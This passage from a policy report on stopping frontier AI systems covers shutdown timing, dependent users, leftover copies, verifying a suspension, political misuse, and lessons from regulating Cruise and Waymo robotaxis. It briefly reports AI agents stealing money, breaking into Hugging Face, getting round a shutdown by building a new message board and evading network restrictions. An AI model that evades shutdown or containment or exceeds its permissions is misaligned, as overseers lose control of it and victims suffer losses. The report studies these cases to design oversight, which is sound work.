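In the case of the thieving agent, reporting takes almost three-quarters of the time, even though the developer meets the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. If the developer telephoned within 30 minutes and a duty officer decided in two hours, the loss would fall to $2.7 million. If the bank's own software blocked the agent as soon as it detected the thefts, the loss would be $300,000. Neither change requires a better detector. When harm takes minutes, waiting for officials is the main delay, so the companies involved should be required to stop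 the system themselves and tell the regulator afterwards.

For most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index automatically halts trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes. An AI regulator could approve similar rules in advance, such as a limit on how much money one company's agents can move in an hour, and test whether they work. People under attack also need the power to block an agent without asking anyone, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had broken in.

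In the case of the bad financial advice, detection takes up 93 per cent of the time. Halving detection time would save $120 million, while halving decision time would save only $7 million. A kill switch that works in seconds would make almost no difference. For slow harms, a regulator should therefore spend its money on complaints, usage data and studies of users.

Deciding whether to intervene can take up most of the response time when people notice a harm but disagree about its cause, as they did for four years with the painkiller Vioxx. An AI regulator can shorten this delay by ordering a decisive test early and restricting the system until the results arrive.

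### People who depend on the system

Suspending a model harms people too. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' records, and a blind person may use it to read letters. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses, and TechTarget advises companies to cover government intervention in their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract can settle who pays for an interruption, but the hospital would still have to work without the model.

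Customers may not be able to switch to another model. Suppose the suspended developer serves 40 per cent of the market and its rivals could each handle 10 per cent more work than they do now. Together they could take on another 6 per cent of the market, leaving 85 per cent of the displaced work without a provider. The shortage would be worst for small customers, since rivals would probably serve their largest clients first.

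Restoring the previous version is often the best solution. Suspending the new model frees the computers it ran on, so the developer needs little spare equipment but must keep the old version tested and ready. A regulator could require this for six months after each major release. It would also have to check whether the old version had the same fault, because successive models often share training data and safeguards.

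Section 8 also lets the Secretary order restrictions on a model for particular people or purposes, so hospitals could keep it while the public lost access. Exempting hospitals makes sense if the danger is that strangers will misuse the model, but it would be much riskier if the model itself were acting against its instructions, because a hospital's copy could do the same.

Perez recommends fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Once a year, a power company or hospital could show its own regulator that it can work for a day without the model. The exercise would cost money and annoy the staff, but it would also prepare them for a cyberattack or technical failure, which could cut off the model as suddenly as a government order.

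### Remaining copies and proof of a shutdown

Shutting down a developer's main service may leave other copies running. Cloud companies often offer the same model from their own servers, and customers may have versions they have retrained. Section 8 covers some of these cases by applying an order to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with them.

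A rival that had independently trained its own model on the suspended model's answers would probably not be bound by the order. A cloud company might argue that serving its own customers isn't acting in concert with the developer, so the order should name every company known to host the model. Perez also wants officials to have emergency authority over infrastructure, so they could order a data centre to stop running a system. This could also stop some copies of open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

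Agents make this harder because a single task may involve one company's model, another's software and a third's servers. Turning off the model may leave behind a half-finished payment or a program the agent installed elsewhere. An agent may also be able to get around the shutdown, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a new message board. Stopping an agent properly therefore includes cancelling its passwords and payment rights, and searching the systems it has used for anything it left behind.

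Officials can check whether a model has been suspended from a public service by sending requests from accounts that the developer doesn't know about. They should also compare the answers with recorded answers from the suspended model, in case the developer has put it back under another name. Internal use is much harder to check. A drop in computing activity proves little, and continued activity doesn't prove that the model is running, because the developer may be using the same machines for other work.

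For a long suspension, the developer could encrypt the weights so that running the model takes two keys, one held by the company and one by the regulator. Examiners would have to watch the encryption and then check the places where staff had previously kept copies. They could still miss a hidden copy, so they would depend partly on whistleblowers. The developer should not delete the weights, because investigators may need to run the model to find out what went wrong.

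### Political misuse

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for reasons other than safety. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael, who is designing the government's process for disclosing AI incidents, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate. Failing to cooperate may justify a fine, but it doesn't show that a company's model is dangerous.

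The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making section 8 the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is the government's stated or provable reason. An administration could describe its order as a trade measure, and the developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive. The clause would be stronger if it covered any order that took a frontier model offline for safety or security reasons.

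The regulator should also have to explain why it has not acted against similar models. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could do what Fable 5 could. A published comparison of the models, with dangerous details removed, would have shown whether the government was treating the company unfairly.

Political favour can also protect a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but section 8 does not oblige the Secretary to act. A simple remedy would be to require the Secretary to issue a written decision within a day or two, with a copy to Congress, even if the decision is to let the model run.

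Foreign users have even less protection, because they can't vote for the government that can order a shutdown. The order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreign users. In July, according to POLITICO, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Foreign governments that worry about this may prefer open-weight models because Washington can't switch them off, but no one else could switch them off in an emergency.

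### Stopping too late and stopping by mistake

People often fail to use a stop button even when anyone may press it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. An AI company should give named staff the duty to stop a system, and protect them from punishment if they stop it in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

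Regulators hesitate too. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a software fix. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came in March 2019, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had done so. The FAA had treated the risk as tolerable for a few months but had misjudged how soon the next crash might come.

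German officials in Hamburg made the opposite mistake in 2011, when they blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*. The source turned out to be sprouted fenugreek seeds. By then shoppers had stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and growers reported losing about €200 million a week. The EU later paid compensation to vegetable farmers in several countries.

An AI regulator will wrongly suspend some systems and fail to stop others that cause harm, and it will hear more about the wrongful suspensions. A suspended company has lawyers and angry customers, while people harmed by a model that stayed online may never learn that officials considered stopping it. The regulator should therefore give its decisions not to intervene the same careful review as its suspensions. If a suspension proves unfounded, the regulator could also compensate customers from a fund that all frontier developers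 pay into. The developer should get nothing if its poor records or slow answers led officials to the wrong conclusion.

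## A regime already at work: automated vehicles

Regulators in the United States have supervised driverless cars in public use for several years, using both recalls and permits. No federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers must keep their vehicles free of safety defects, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and require a recall if it finds a defect. California also requires permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend. In 2023 both regulators dealt with the same crash, so their methods can be compared directly.

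### The federal crash reports

Until 2021 NHTSA had few timely reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, and some manufacturers reported much more than others. It then issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to 106 manufacturers and operators, including companies that only test prototypes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

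A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The crash must therefore be reported even if the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
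| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the car hit another vehicle or object, or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash, and a news story or a customer's complaint is enough. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. A late or untruthful report can cost it up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

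NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies no longer have to report the worst crashes within a day, file updates at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to report, or send a monthly report when they have had no crashes. The $1,000 threshold is also new. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that fail to report.

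NHTSA kept these rules unchanged in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, which should take the companies 19,208 hours to prepare, or the work of about ten full-time employees across the whole industry. The order expires three years after its issue, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

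### What the reports can't show

The reports are useful for drawing attention to individual crashes, and NHTSA credits them with informing numerous investigations. But they are a poor guide to which company is safest, because companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. A fleet with ten crashes in 2 million miles has a fifth as many crashes as a fleet with 50 in 50 million miles, but five times the crash rate.

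Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi has many sensors and belongs to the company that runs it, so the company usually knows about a crash at once. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a manufacturer may hear of a crash late or never. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one detects 90 through its cars' data connections and the other hears about only 20, the first will look more than four times as dangerous only because it monitors its cars better.

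Several organisations asked NHTSA to close these gaps. The agency declined to require mileage, near-miss reports or independent checks of crash reports, mainly because of the burden on companies. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This approach is reasonable for a system meant to pick out crashes for investigation, but it leaves NHTSA without a routine way to tell whether a fleet is getting safer.

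### What happened at Cruise

Cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, had driven more than 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran her over and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, so the car started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

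Much of what the public knows about the next three weeks comes from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The software engineer Dan Luu has summarised it in detail. The car could have driven as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the car registered as a faulty sensor.

Within three minutes the car had sent Cruise two short video clips, but neither showed the dragging. A full 45-second video was ready at 2.14 a.m., after the car had returned to the depot. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, and by morning more than 100 employees knew what had happened. Senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the accident. When engineers and safety staff asked that day whether to take the fleet off the road, the chief executive and the chief operating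 officer said no.

Cruise met NHTSA at 10.30 a.m. and the DMV an hour later. Its staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a bad internet connection apparently interrupted it, and they said nothing about the dragging at either meeting. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, supported the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive.

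The written reports are harder to excuse. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 p.m. and filed its first crash report an hour later without mentioning the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the ten-day report that the rules then required. The paralegal who filed that report had not been told to add anything.

The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, according to Transport Topics. It asked Cruise for the video on 10 October and received it on the 13th. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect. The *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the permit to carry the public gives two reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV would then have had to hold within 21 days, but the cars had to stay off the road in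 the meantime.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. On 2 November it finally described the dragging in a federal report and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million and submit a plan for complying with the order. By then it had amended four earlier crash reports that left out details. Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) adds that Cruise had to report regularly on its operations and meet NHTSA every quarter.

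### The power that worked

The suspension stopped the cars in California on the day the DMV ordered it, 22 days after the crash. NHTSA had received the full video within 17 hours of the crash but did not open an investigation until 16 October. That investigation also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise recalled the cars nine days after the suspension. It might have done so without the suspension, but its executives had known about the dragging for three weeks before it and had kept the cars running.

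The DMV's second reason for suspending Cruise's permit, that the company had left out important information, may be the more useful one for other regulators. It is hard to prove from one accident that a whole fleet is unsafe, and much easier to prove that a company left something out. The DMV could suspend the permit on that ground alone, so Cruise had a strong reason to be open with it, though Cruise's managers don't seem to have understood this until too late.

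Both regulators depended on Cruise for the best evidence. They weren't at the scene when firefighters lifted the car off the woman, or when a Cruise contractor photographed marks on the road that showed how far the car had moved. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring companies to upload the complete recording and vehicle data within a day of any serious injury. It should also require a written account of every movement the car made, because officials who watch a confusing video once may miss the most important part.

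Quinn Emanuel's investigation also had a gap. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. OpenAI's limits on the outside investigation of its agents in 2026 created a similar problem.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, repeatedly broke this rule. Some slowed or stopped and then drove on. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

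Outsiders seem to have alerted NHTSA to Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) recounts that the agency opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. Crash reports would not have revealed the problem, because NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact and these cars hadn't hit anyone. Near-miss reports might have revealed it, but seven months later NHTSA declined to require them.

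Waymo finished updating the software in every affected car on 17 November 2025, before it filed a recall on 10 December. No car had to go to a garage. The recall was still useful because it put the defect and the promised repair on record and gave NHTSA something to check.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations. If Waymo's cars had committed 10 violations in 10 million miles before the update and 15 in 60 million miles afterwards, most would have come after it even though the rate had fallen by three-quarters. But each new case is a reason to ask whether the original defect remains or the cars have another one. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is weak evidence because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody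 sees it and issues a ticket.

In 2026 Waymo also recalled thousands of cars that could drive through construction zones at speed, and stopped using freeways in the meantime, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Leaving the freeways limited the danger without shutting down the whole service. In July NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told the industry to keep its cars out of the way of emergency vehicles.

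Morrison now wants federal standards for how automated cars behave, with tests that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a car complies. NHTSA hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. If it does, it will have set standards after several years of watching cars in use, much as the United States did with medicines.

### California's newer powers

In April 2026 California made the biggest changes to its automated vehicle rules since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to operate commercially. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also write a safety case, a structured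 argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

These tests should catch common faults, but they will miss most rare ones. If a car makes a mistake once in 5 million miles, it has about a 1 per cent chance of making it during a 50,000-mile test. Cruise's accident was about that rare, so California's permits were more useful for letting the DMV take cars off the road than for screening them beforehand.

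The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. After the school-bus violations, for example, it could have kept Waymo away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day. Restricting location would have done little about Cruise's fault, since a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any street. Cutting a fleet from 400 cars to 100 would reduce such accidents by about three-quarters if each car drove as much as before, but it wouldn't make any car safer. The DMV would still need to suspend a permit in a case like Cruise's.

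Local emergency officials can order every automated car out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Companies must also report miles travelled, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck, so the DMV can calculate how often these events occur per mile and find some problems before they cause a crash.

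| | Federal | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before public use | No approval | Permits, test miles and a safety case |
| Routine data | Crashes | Crashes, miles, hard braking and failures |
| First formal action against Cruise | Investigation after 14 days | Suspension after 22 days |
| Main threat to a company | Recall or fine | Limits on operations, or loss of the permit |
| Area covered | Whole country | California |

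California has more information and can stop a company faster, but only within the state. The school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta happened outside the DMV's jurisdiction, whereas a federal recall covers a company's cars everywhere. Having two regulators also helped in the Cruise case, where the DMV acted after NHTSA told it about the dragging. This arrangement may not last, because NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state ones.

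### What would work for general-purpose AI

The rule that an unverified report starts the deadline would work well for AI. The deadline in California's AI law starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Under a rule like NHTSA's, a credible complaint that an agent had entered someone else's computer would start the deadline. Some reports would be wrong, but the developer could correct them later.

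AI regulators should also copy the software recall. An AI developer can change a model or a filter overnight without telling anyone what was wrong with the old one. If it had to file a short public notice whenever it fixed a serious safety fault, officials could check some months later whether the fault had come back. The Waymo case shows why they should check, since the violations continued after the company had installed its update in every affected car.

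California's graduated limits have fairly close equivalents for AI agents, such as caps on how many a developer runs or how much money they may move. Keeping agents out of a particular place would be harder. A robotaxi company knows where each car is and can send it elsewhere, but OpenAI's agents got around the network restrictions meant to contain them.

Other parts of the vehicle regime depend on easily recognised incidents and a consistent measure of use, which AI lacks. Almost anyone can recognise a collision, so companies have little room to dispute one, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice caused an injury or an agent exceeded its instructions. Miles are also a much better measure of use than AI tasks, since one task may be a single question and another a week of programming. An AI regulator could still compare successive versions of the same product, but comparisons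 between companies would be less reliable.

Outsiders can also identify a car's owner. When a Waymo passes a school bus, witnesses can see whose car it is and where it happened, and they can film it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to defend itself against agents without knowing who was running them. Many conversations with chatbots have no witness except the user, who may not realise that anything is wrong. An AI regulator would therefore get less help from outsiders than NHTSA got from the schools in Austin and Atlanta, and would have to rely more on developers' logs.

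Even a recall wouldn't work for every AI system. Cruise could update all 950 of its cars because it operated them all, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that others have downloaded.
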